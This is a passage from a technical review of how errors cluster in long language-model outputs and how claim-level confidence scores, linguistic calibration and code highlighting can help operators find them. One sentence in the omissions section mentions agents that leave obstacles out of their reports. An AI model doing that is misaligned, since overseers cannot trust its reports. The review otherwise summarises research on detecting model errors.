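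Zhao and colleagues also altered facts in the first sentence, such as the date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. The precision of the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the first sentence was no worse overall.

The correlation formula subtracts each biography's own error rate, so it does not measure whether some biographies have more errors than others, for example because the person is obscure or the model has confused two people with the same name. An operator who finds one error may therefore have more reason to doubt the rest of the text than a correlation of 0.1 suggests.

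In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that errors made by small open models also cluster. In texts that mixed supported and unsupported claims, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 for one with 8 billion parameters. The larger model made fewer errors, but they were more clustered. These ratios are compatible with the GPT-4o result, which was a factor of about two (19% against 9%).

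Studies disagree about whether errors build up over a text. Chakrabarti found that the error rate generally rose from the start of a response to its end, and argues that early errors cause later ones. Zhao and colleagues also found lower precision in longer biographies (94.5% at about 100 words, 90.5% at about 500), but attribute the drop mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise towards the end of the texts it examined. Position in the text is therefore a weak guide to where an operator should check.

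Chakrabarti also found that a common measure of a model's uncertainty was about 30% lower on errors that directly followed another error than on the first error in a run, so later errors may be harder to spot from their scores.

### Unexpected tokens and wrong tokens

A token's generation probability can be a poor guide to whether the token is correct, even though it is readily available as a score. A model naming a new variable might assign 25% each to "total", "result", "amount" and "balance", all of which would work equally well. The same model could assign 97% to a "1" that should have been "-1". In the example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, the function's name stood out for its low generation probability, but the missing minus sign did not.

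A proposed alternative to generation probability is *edit probability*, the estimated chance that a person will have to change or delete a token to get code that meets their needs. It would be near zero for any of the four variable names and high for the wrong "1". The model does not produce this number while generating code, so developers must estimate it, for example from records of what programmers changed in similar code. In an experiment with 30 programmers, highlights based on edit probability helped, but those based on generation probability did not.

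Multiplying the generation probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the chance of that exact wording, not the chance that the sentence is true. The product can be low even for a true sentence, because the model could have expressed the same fact in many other ways. For 20 tokens with a probability of 80% each, it is about 1%. The geometric mean removes the effect of length and gives 80%, but it still measures how predictable the wording is. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) adapted short-answer uncertainty methods for long texts and found them less effective there.

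### Different doubts need different responses

Even an accurate estimate of the chance of error may not tell the operator what to do about it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, which the question does not mention. They express this kind of doubt as a sum over the things the user might mean (an integral in the original):

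$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)$$

Suppose a film opened on different days in two countries. If a model has both dates right but can't determine which country the user means, it gives each date 50%. If it can identify the country but not which of two dates is correct, it also gives each date 50%. Asking the user would resolve the doubt about the country, while looking up the film would resolve the doubt about the date.

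The table adds matters of taste to the kinds of doubt that Kirchhof and colleagues describe.

| Source of doubt | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | "Do something with these sales figures" | Asking the user |
| Missing context | A release date with no country given | Asking, or answering for each country |
| Missing knowledge | A little-known person's birthday | A reliable source |
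| Equivalent wordings | "Purchased" or "bought" | Nothing, since both are right |
| Taste | A formal or a friendly greeting | The operator's preference |

Statisticians traditionally divide uncertainty into *epistemic*, which more knowledge could reduce, and *aleatoric*, which it could not. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this division breaks down in conversation. If a request leaves out the country, a system that must answer at once cannot reduce the uncertainty, but one that can ask the user can. More training would not remove it, because only the user knows which country they meant. Such gaps are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a set of real Google queries were ambiguous. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also treats incomplete requests separately from gaps in the model's knowledge.

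A single letter may contain a date that needs a source, an instruction that needs clarifying and a greeting that could be worded in several ways. One score for the letter would combine these different kinds of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather have systems describe the competing possibilities, the reasons for the uncertainty and what would reduce it. They accept that a number works better when other software has to act on it.

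### Omissions leave nothing to mark

A hospital discharge summary can omit the patient's penicillin allergy even if every claim in it is true. No token, line or claim contains the error, so none would get a low score for it. Similarly, the 1.5 expected errors in the 30-claim report do not include omissions.

Measuring omissions requires a list of what the text should have contained. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, calculate the share of relevant facts that a text covers:

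$$S = \frac{|A_{in}|}{|A_{in}| + |A_{out}|}$$

*A_in* is the set of relevant facts that the text includes, and *A_out* is the set that it omits. Dejl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to compile a definitive list of relevant facts, so they compare the text with a chosen collection of documents and assume that the collection contains everything important. They could find different omissions with a different collection.

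Jafari and colleagues build their lists by having a language model rate each fact for relevance and importance. The lists averaged only 7 to 11 facts per request, and the models tested were small or old, so the absolute scores are weak evidence about current systems. The results still illustrate a tension between completeness and precision. Of the six models compared on one set of requests, the one that wrote the most claims covered the largest share of the listed facts (44%) but had the lowest precision (29%). An operator who deletes every doubtful claim makes the remaining text more reliable but may create new omissions.

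*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026), a paper on clinical tools, points out that source references help people catch invented claims but that omissions have no equivalent safeguard. The software may fail to find the relevant record, or the model may leave it out of its answer. A summary can also cite an old laboratory result accurately but overlook a newer one, and someone who checked the claim against its source would find nothing wrong.

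AI checkers may also have difficulty noticing what an output leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could detect omitted information, and the models of the time did poorly, especially when little was missing. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. Newer models may have improved. The result still suggests one advantage of forms with fixed headings, where a blank under "Allergies" is at least visible. Agents that leave obstacles out of their reports pose a similar problem.

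### Defining calibration by the reader

A long text is not simply right or wrong, but a reader's answer to a specific question about its subject can be. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, base their definition of calibration on this. Someone asks a model for a text *z* and reads it. Later they face a question *x*, such as "What is the correct diagnosis?", and use the text to assign a probability to each possible answer. Band and colleagues call this forecast *f(x, z)*. The model is calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version, which considers only the reader's top answer, this means:

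$$P(\text{top answer is right} \mid \text{reader's confidence in it} = c) = c$$

The definition treats each question separately, so there is no need to combine claim scores. It gives most weight to the claims people ask about. It does not require a percentage on every sentence, because "probably" or a list of alternatives can also lead a reader to a sound forecast.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to write text that conveys how confident it is in each claim. They first had it write eight paragraphs on each topic. Claude 2 then merged these into one paragraph that expressed confidence in each claim according to how many of the eight made it. If most gave one answer and a few gave another, the merged paragraph would include both, with suitable probabilities. They then trained Llama to write paragraphs like these directly.

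In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model according to the forecast its text produced:

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

where *y* is the right answer. This rule rewards honesty about uncertainty. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 75% of the time. A text that leads readers to put 75% on it earns an average reward of −0.56, while one that leads them to 95% earns −0.79, because the penalty is severe when the answer is wrong. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive for training, so other language models extracted the possible answers from each text and assigned the probabilities.

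Band and colleagues then tested the texts with human readers on about 1,000 trivia questions and compared the results with those from the same base model trained only for accuracy.

| | Share of readers' top answers right | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After the first stage | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The 0.404 is the error rate, because readers were almost completely confident in text without hedges. Much of the improvement therefore came from expressing any doubt at all. A tougher comparison is the untrained model given eight examples of hedged paragraphs. With simulated readers, its calibration error was 0.257, compared with 0.108 after the full training.

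Calibration was worse on unfamiliar material, with an error of 0.342 on biomedical questions. When the model wrote biographies, a task it had not trained on, its error measured claim by claim was 0.266, compared with 0.601 for the model trained for accuracy. The share of true claims also rose from 40% to 47%, but Band and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to the model making less precise claims. An operator may prefer a vague true claim to a precise false one, but the vague claim may not answer their question.

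The human readers differed from typical operators. Band and colleagues told them to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. The researchers used two tests to choose 15 readers from 117 candidates, then dropped five whose answers had stopped agreeing with those of Claude 2, which was also the simulated reader. The remaining readers' confidence in the fully trained model's texts still had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude 2's.

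A text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% will make different forecasts from someone who takes it to mean 80%. A doctor who has examined the patient will combine the text with evidence the model lacks, so the doctor's forecasts may be poor even if the text is calibrated for readers who rely on it alone. The training also requires developers to guess what readers will ask. If nobody asks about allergies during training, the reward does not penalize leaving them out. The participants only made forecasts, so the study does not show whether operators would find more errors or make better choices about what to check.

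Most later work has addressed only parts of the problem. *LoVeC* (2025) leaves out the reader and trains a model to score each statement from 0 to 10, rewarding scores that match the statement's correctness. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes statements less specific so that they are more reliable, for example by saying "in the 1940s" instead of naming a year.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) account for differences between readers by representing the confidence a statement conveys as a range of probabilities that different readers might infer from it. They describe this range by its average and by how closely readers agree. Their system adjusts the average to match how often such statements are right, then rewrites the answer with hedging phrases that convey the adjusted confidence. It doesn't adjust the level of agreement because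 there is no obvious target. They tested the system on question-answering benchmarks, not long reports, and used language models to judge how readers would interpret the hedging phrases.

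## Estimating which claims in a long text are wrong

Software needs a score for how likely a claim is to be right before it can highlight or hedge the doubtful ones. Looking up every claim is slow and requires a source that covers the subject. Many methods therefore rely only on the model, using its answers when asked again, the probabilities it gave to its tokens, or the confidence it states.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that most of these methods share. Software splits the text into units and scores each one, then combines the scores if the operator wants one figure for the whole text.

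The units can be sentences or atomic claims. Simple language software can find sentences, but extracting claims takes a language model, which must also replace words such as "she" so that each claim makes sense alone. In the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, a typical output had about 25 claims, or five per sentence. One bad claim can make a whole sentence fail, so sentences fail more often than claims. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an automated grader found support for 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences. When a sentence gets a low score, the operator must also work out which of its claims is doubtful.

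### Asking again and measuring agreement

The simplest way to score a claim is to give the model the same request several more times and see how many of the new answers support the claim. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it has learned well and to vary what it makes up. An entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, does the comparing. The score for a claim *s* is

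$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

where *m* is the number of new answers and *p_e* is the probability that answer *y_j* implies the claim.

In this invented example, a model's biography of an astronomer includes the claim "She joined the observatory in 1931", and the software samples five more biographies of her from the same model.

| Sample | Date given | Probability that it implies the claim | Probability that it contradicts the claim |
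|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1931 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1934 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1931 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 5 | None | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The score is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.02 + 0.90 + 0.03) / 5 = 0.57. Sample 5 only leaves out the date, but it lowers the score almost as much as sample 3. Averaging the probability that each sample does *not* contradict the claim instead gives 0.79, because the missing date then counts in the claim's favour.

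Bouchard and colleagues found that the entailment score separated correct claims from wrong ones better than the non-contradiction score in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tried. This may be because models mention well-learned facts more consistently. But the entailment score is also low for true but minor details that most samples would leave out.

Sampling more than five answers brought almost no further improvement. The score is also not the probability that a claim is right. Most of the claim scores tested were at best moderately calibrated, so a developer would have to rescale them before showing them as percentages.

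### More elaborate comparisons

Entailment models can struggle when one of the texts is long. *Matching* avoids this by splitting the samples too and comparing each unit with the most similar unit in each sample. Because the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of units (25 claims in each text and ten samples require 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250), Bouchard and colleagues tested matching only on sentences.

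*Graph methods* collect the distinct claims from all the sampled answers and link each claim to every answer that implies it. Counting a claim's links gives essentially the same score as before. Other measures also use the rest of the network. For example, *closeness centrality* is high for a claim that is only a few links away from all other claims and answers.

A third approach, *re-asking*, turns the claim into a question, such as "When did she join the observatory?", and asks the model that question several times without showing it the biography. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues extended to long texts in 2024, measures how much the answers vary. Software groups answers that have the same meaning and computes

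$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where *p_k* is the share of answers in group *k*. If three of five answers are 1931, one is 1934 and one is 1929, the entropy is 0.95. It is 0 if all five agree and 1.61 if all five differ.

Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods on outputs from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The table shows the range of AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) across the models, using the best version of each method. The costs are for a text with 25 claims in five sentences, using the same settings as the experiments.

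| Method | Extra model calls | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims: entailment | 11 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claims: graph | 31 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claims: re-asking | 176 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentences: entailment | 10 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentences: matching | 10 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentences: re-asking | 65 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

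Simple entailment was the best method or within 0.01 of the best in every claim-level comparison, and it used about a third as many model calls as the graph methods. Scores for claims were more informative than scores for sentences, though part of that gap may exist because the test excluded subjective claims but kept every sentence.

Re-asking did badly on claims partly because many claims are hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so varied answers do not indicate an error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the expected answer. A sentence that lists all her professions is easier to turn into a good question.

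Bakman and colleagues had more success with questions, especially when they generated five per claim and averaged the results. Their best variant has the model answer each question again and treats the claim as highly uncertain if the new answer contradicts it. But they compared this with applying short-answer methods directly to the claim and the original request, which is a weaker baseline than checking the claim against resampled texts.

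Averaging the claim scores was the best way overall to get a single score for the whole text. Taking the minimum instead lowered the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17. However, the test favoured averaging, because it measured accuracy as the share of units that were right. A test of whether a text contained any error might have favoured the minimum.

### Reading token probabilities

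Resampling multiplies the compute needed for an answer. Token probabilities are available after a single pass, but they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by checking whether the likely alternatives contradict each other.

In one example, a model is writing a price and has produced "$1,". The model is uncertain about the price if "699" and "499" are both likely to come next, but only about the wording if "an" and "the" are both likely a few words later. To tell these cases apart, the method uses counts of which tokens appear next to each other in Wikipedia. Tokens with similar neighbours, such as "699" and "499", can replace each other in a sentence and therefore probably state competing facts. A token's score is high only if the probability is spread over several candidates and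 those candidates conflict. The software then combines the token scores within each claim.

When the method flagged only the most suspicious claims, catching at most a fifth of the errors, its average precision was 78%, meaning that about 78% of the flagged claims were wrong. The average precision of an older method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), was 69%. CCP was slightly better overall but at least eight times slower.

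Resampling seems to separate right claims from wrong ones better than token methods do. Fan, Duan and Xu (*IUQ*, 2026) found that CCP, a token method, had an average AUROC of 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on more varied topics, compared with 0.83 and 0.72 for entailment across resampled answers. Token methods also need access to the model's probabilities, which Fan and colleagues did not have for GPT-4o.

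### Asking the model how sure it is

*Verbalised confidence* needs only the text the model returns. Software can ask the model for a confidence score for each claim after the answer is finished, or a developer can train the model to add scores as it writes. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, asking afterwards worked better than re-asking but worse than entailment-based or graph-based methods. *LoVeC*, which is trained to score each statement as it writes, was about 20 times faster than resampling methods.

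Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, combine a verification score with agreement across samples:

$$conf(s) = \alpha\,freq(s) + (1-\alpha)\,ver(s)$$

Here *freq* is the share of samples that contain the claim, *ver* is the verification score and *α* sets the balance between them. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, *ver* is its verbalised confidence. If four of five samples contain a claim, the verbalised confidence is 60% and *α* is 0.5, the combined score is 70%. No single value of *α* worked well for all ten combinations of model and dataset, and in seven of them the reported results used only one of the two signals.

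The results also depended heavily on the questions. On ordinary trivia, GPT-4o's claim scores had an expected calibration error of 0.006. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the error was 0.412 and the AUROC was 0.37. An AUROC below 0.5 means wrong claims tended to have higher confidence scores than right ones.

### When the model repeats its mistake

A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in every sample, and a method that measures agreement between samples will then rate the misconception as reliable. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that mainstream methods therefore measure how stable an answer is, not whether it is true.

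Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect on short factual answers. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. Semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse. Token probabilities and the model's own assessment of its answer also did worse on self-consistent errors, though not always as badly.

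Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that repeated. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained to follow instructions. More than 68% of one group of confident errors persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers with a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.54. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that repeated errors were also harder to detect in diffusion models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time.

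*DECK* sorts errors by which methods could detect them:

| | Wrong answer varies between samples | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Resampling can detect it | Neither method can detect it |
| **Low token probability** | Both methods can detect it | Token probabilities can detect it |

A second language model acting as a judge could in principle detect an error in any of the four cells, provided it does not share the misconception. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They also trained a detector on the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. Adding the internal activity of a second model reading the answer raised the detector's AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

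A second model is less useful when no model could know the answer. On a set of unanswerable questions, the best scores in each family that *DECK* tested, including scores from judges, had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.59.

Long texts can also repeat an error because the model builds on what it has already written. Fan and colleagues describe a model that gave a historical figure the wrong profession and then invented a life to match. Its other sampled biographies of the figure were similar, so the false claims looked reliable. But the model gave inconsistent answers when asked about the profession in a separate session.

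Their method therefore combines resampling with re-asking. It turns each claim into up to three questions, has the model answer them without seeing the biography, and checks how far the answers contradict that claim and the ones before it. It also lowers the scores of claims that follow a contradicted one. Compared with entailment alone, the method raised the average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86 on biographies and from 0.72 to 0.74 on varied topics. It used about 47% more tokens than a graph method. Measuring only the uncertainty of the separate answers worked worse than entailment, as in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues. Re-asking therefore seems more useful as an addition to resampling than as a replacement.

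### Testing the scores where the right answer is certain

Most of these tests used a language model to decide which claims were right. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the claims and grade them against Wikipedia. Grading mistakes can make a confidence score look better or worse than it is, especially if the grader and the score are wrong about the same claims.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) evaluate LLM uncertainty on tasks with exactly one right output. Their main tests include multiplying matrices, predicting what a program will return, and writing the complement of a DNA sequence. Software generates each problem and its solution, then checks every unit of the model's output against that solution for an exact match. In a matrix, each number is a unit and each row is a line. They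 tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

They measured AUROC both by pooling the units from all outputs and by comparing units only within the same output. Pooling can give a good result simply because units in easy problems have higher scores than units in hard ones. Comparing within an output is closer to the operator's problem of finding the errors in one document, and many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7 this way for single units. Pooled results were clearly better for whole lines than for single units.

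This seems to conflict with the finding by Bouchard and colleagues that claims are easier to judge than sentences. But Amit and colleagues used token probabilities and verbalised confidence rather than resampling, and a row of numbers is quite different from a sentence of prose. The best unit size may depend on both the scoring method and the material. In the tests by Amit and colleagues, token probabilities consistently beat verbalised confidence.

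Reasoning before answering made the outputs more accurate but the confidence scores less informative. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason, and also tried prompting the ordinary models to work step by step. Reasoning raised the share of correct units by 78% and lowered the confidence scores' AUROC by 23%, both in relative terms. One possible explanation is that the answer is already fixed before the model writes the final output, so the model copies it with high probability whether or not it is right.

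The tests also add to the disagreement about whether early errors cause later ones. In the DNA task, when Amit and colleagues replaced correct units in the model's output with wrong ones and had it continue, later units became less accurate, even though each DNA letter can be translated independently of the others. Zhao and colleagues had found almost no such effect when they altered the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies. Errors may spread more easily in long, repetitive outputs than in prose.

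These tasks give clean measurements but differ from most of what operators read. A report has many acceptable wordings and some claims that are hard to verify. The comparison also depends on exact position, so if a model omits one number, the numbers after it may count as wrong even if they are otherwise correct.

### Training a model to score its own claims

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes CURE, a method that trains a model to estimate confidence as part of its reasoning. The model first reasons about which information is reliable and which is uncertain. It then lists atomic claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and writes the final text from that list.

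Training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples, and then learns to make claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
2. It learns from pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidence. The preferred output has higher confidence in right claims and lower confidence in wrong ones.
3. It earns a reward for right claims and a penalty for wrong ones. This stage adjusts only the wording of the claims, so that it does not undo what the model has learned about confidence.

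Liu and Wang separated the last two stages because training for accuracy and confidence together made the model overconfident. As the model became more accurate, it could easily earn reward by giving nearly every claim a high score, and about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of requests. The baseline for accuracy is L2RF, a method that trains for accuracy, detail and relevance but not confidence. The baseline for AUROC is the original model's token probabilities.

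| | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims right, L2RF | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| Claims right, CURE | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |
| AUROC, original model | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, CURE | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

CURE improved accuracy on all three sets, but on biographies its scores were no better at separating right claims from wrong ones, and their calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19. Another small model, Qwen3 4B, improved on all three sets, and its AUROC on FactBench rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Liu and Wang did not compare CURE's scores with agreement across resampled answers, so CURE may need less computation than resampling without being better at identifying wrong claims. CURE also requires retraining the model, which most organisations cannot do with a commercial one.

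### How good the scores are on recent models

The evidence on recent models is limited. Bouchard and colleagues tested claim scores on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best had AUROCs of 0.76 on biographies and 0.67 on science and geography. Amit and colleagues tested newer models, but only on tasks with exact answers and without resampling. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

Better models do not always produce more informative scores. In *DECK*, the best AUROC on one set of trivia questions was 0.84 for the small Llama 3 8B but about 0.67 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But on questions about people and things of varying fame, the two stronger models' scores were slightly better than Llama's.

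A cut-off that works on one kind of material may also fail on another. Bakman and colleagues set cut-offs to catch a chosen share of wrong trivia answers. With Llama 3 8B's own assessment of its answers, the share caught differed from the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when they set the cut-off using other trivia questions, and by 25.5 points when they used maths problems. With semantic entropy, the average difference rose only from 3.5 to 7.3 points.

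Suppose a report has 30 claims, three of them wrong, and software uses such scores to flag doubtful claims. If its cut-off also flags a fifth of the correct claims, the operator has to check about five correct claims as well as any errors the software catches. The table assumes that scores for correct and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Errors flagged, out of 3 (average) |
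|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 0.6 |
| 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 2.8 |

With an AUROC of 0.80, near the top of the range for biographies, an operator who checked only the flagged claims would miss about a third of the errors. About a quarter of the flagged claims would be wrong. If a better model made one error in 30 claims and the AUROC stayed the same, only about a tenth of the flagged claims would be wrong, and the operator might start to ignore the flags.

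## Finding and marking the code most likely to need changing

For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine workshops in which 43 software professionals discussed what they would want to know about an AI system that writes code. One mock-up put a wavy underline beneath each line the model had generated with low confidence, much as a word processor marks a misspelling. Participants thought this would draw their attention to weak code, but they also wanted to know why a line was doubtful and what else the model could have written there. Some wanted graded levels, such as green, yellow and red zones, so that they could start with the worst lines. Others wanted to run the doubtful code on its own, or to have the system ask what they had meant.

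The workshops recorded what programmers wanted, but nobody tested whether it would help them. The mock-up also assumed that software could find doubtful lines by combining the generation probabilities of their tokens.

Spiess, Gros and colleagues found that such combined probabilities are a poor guide to whether code works (*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, 2024). They tested three now-old models (GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2) on completing lines, writing functions and repairing bugs. For line completion, they used 1,988 functions from popular open-source Python projects and ran each project's own tests. About a third of GPT-3.5's completions passed. Among those whose tokens had an average probability above 90%, only 52% passed. Across all tasks and measures, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

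Codex's probabilities were well calibrated for predicting the next token in existing code, the task it was trained for, but they may not be well calibrated for whether a whole line passes its tests. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls a failing program with a high reliability score an "overconfident failure". A system that accepts code based on its score may accept such a program.

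Rescaling the scores cut the average calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03, but often only by moving every score close to the average pass rate. The best rescaled scores had a skill score of about 0.15. Rescaling also transferred poorly between tasks. When Spiess and colleagues fitted the rescaling to line completions and applied it to whole functions, the skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than giving every function the average score.

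Methods adapted from work on ordinary text look more promising for whole programs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between estimated uncertainty and correctness. But such an estimate covers the whole program, so a programmer warned of a likely fault still has to find it.

### An experiment with two kinds of marks

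Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether marks on tokens with a high edit probability (those a programmer will probably have to change or delete) help more than marks on tokens with a low generation probability. They used three short Python tasks, for each of which Codex had written one flawed solution in June 2022:

- **Ugly Number:** check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. The logic was broadly right, but the code contained many errors, including syntax that does not exist in Python.
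- **Base 7:** write a number in base 7. The code added an extra "0" to every answer.
- **Most Common Word:** find the most frequent word that is not on a banned list. The code had two small errors.

To estimate edit probabilities, the researchers first had six programmers correct each solution. A token's edit probability was the share of the six who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. The interface marked tokens that at least four programmers had edited. A comparison version marked tokens with a generation probability below 69.4%. These cut-offs kept the total marked text almost equal, at 203 and 205 characters.

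The two kinds of marks were on very different parts of the code. In the Base 7 solution, the marks based on edit probability were only on the surplus "0", while those based on generation probability were on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

Thirty other programmers, all from one large technology company, then did the three tasks. Each did one task without marks and one with each kind of mark, in random order, with a limit of ten minutes per task.

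| | No marks | Generation probability | Edit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Rated usefulness of the marks (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Participants who ranked this version first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

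Programmers were clearly faster with edit-probability marks than with generation-probability marks. The evidence that they were faster with edit-probability marks than with no marks is weaker (p = 0.066), although the time limit may have hidden part of the difference. They also added significantly fewer characters with edit-probability marks than with no marks. The differences in tests passed look large but were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that either kind of mark made the final code better or worse.

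People tend to change tokens with a high edit probability anyway, so the researchers also looked at the same tokens when they were unmarked. Programmers left 54% of them unchanged without marks and 35% with marks, so the marks prompted extra edits. For tokens with a low generation probability, the figures were 77% without marks and 74% with marks, so marking them made little difference. Programmers apparently edited a marked token mostly when they could see something wrong with it.

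Participants rated even the edit-probability marks only neutral for usefulness. One participant could not tell whether to delete the marked text, add to it or rewrite the whole line. The rankings are harder to interpret because people seem to have judged each version mainly by how good Codex's code was for the task they happened to do with it.

The experiment tested edit probability under the most favorable conditions, because the estimates came from people correcting the same code. A real assistant would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Even so, the estimates were too high. At least two-thirds of the first group had changed each marked token, but the second group, working without marks, changed those tokens only 46% of the time.

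There were also far fewer edit-probability marks in two of the three tasks, so less clutter may explain part of the benefit. All three solutions were wrong, so the experiment did not test how programmers treat marks on working code. Codex is an old model, and current models probably make few errors as obvious as using words from another programming language.

Good marks can also encourage people to stop too early. Deleting the marked "0" in the Base 7 solution made it pass the tests, but it still failed in a special case that the code did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-probability marks submitted it in that state, a similar share to the other groups (three of ten and two of eleven). They did so sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 9.1 and 7.5. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but several participants said in interviews that they assumed unmarked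 code was correct.

Marking tokens by generation probability is still a familiar design. Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance with an image from February 2024, uses this design as an example of how to show users what a system can do well. The page also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their users.

### How programmers want doubt displayed

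After the tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants mock-ups of other designs. A single score for the whole solution was unpopular because it did not help them find errors. One person saw little difference between 80% and 90%, and another said a low score would make them throw the code away and start again.

Almost everyone also rejected exact percentages that appeared when they hovered over a mark. They had no context for interpreting the numbers and did not want to spend time on them while coding. Several preferred darker and lighter shading, which would show them where to look first in a long program.

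Sun and colleagues had found that programmers wanted to see alternatives. These participants, however, saw little use in alternatives for a single token, because they could type a small correction faster than choose one from a menu. They were more interested in alternatives for a whole line or block. Some also wanted the marks to cover whole blocks.

Participants disliked marks that changed while they typed and suggested a button to refresh the marks or a slider to adjust their sensitivity. When the model's uncertainty was very high, participants preferred no suggestion to one covered in marks.

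In both studies, programmers asked for reasons as well as marks, but bad reasons may be worse than none. In an experiment reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. Low-quality explanations cut the odds of a right judgement by about 40% and made the programmers more confident.

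### Learning from repairs instead of edits

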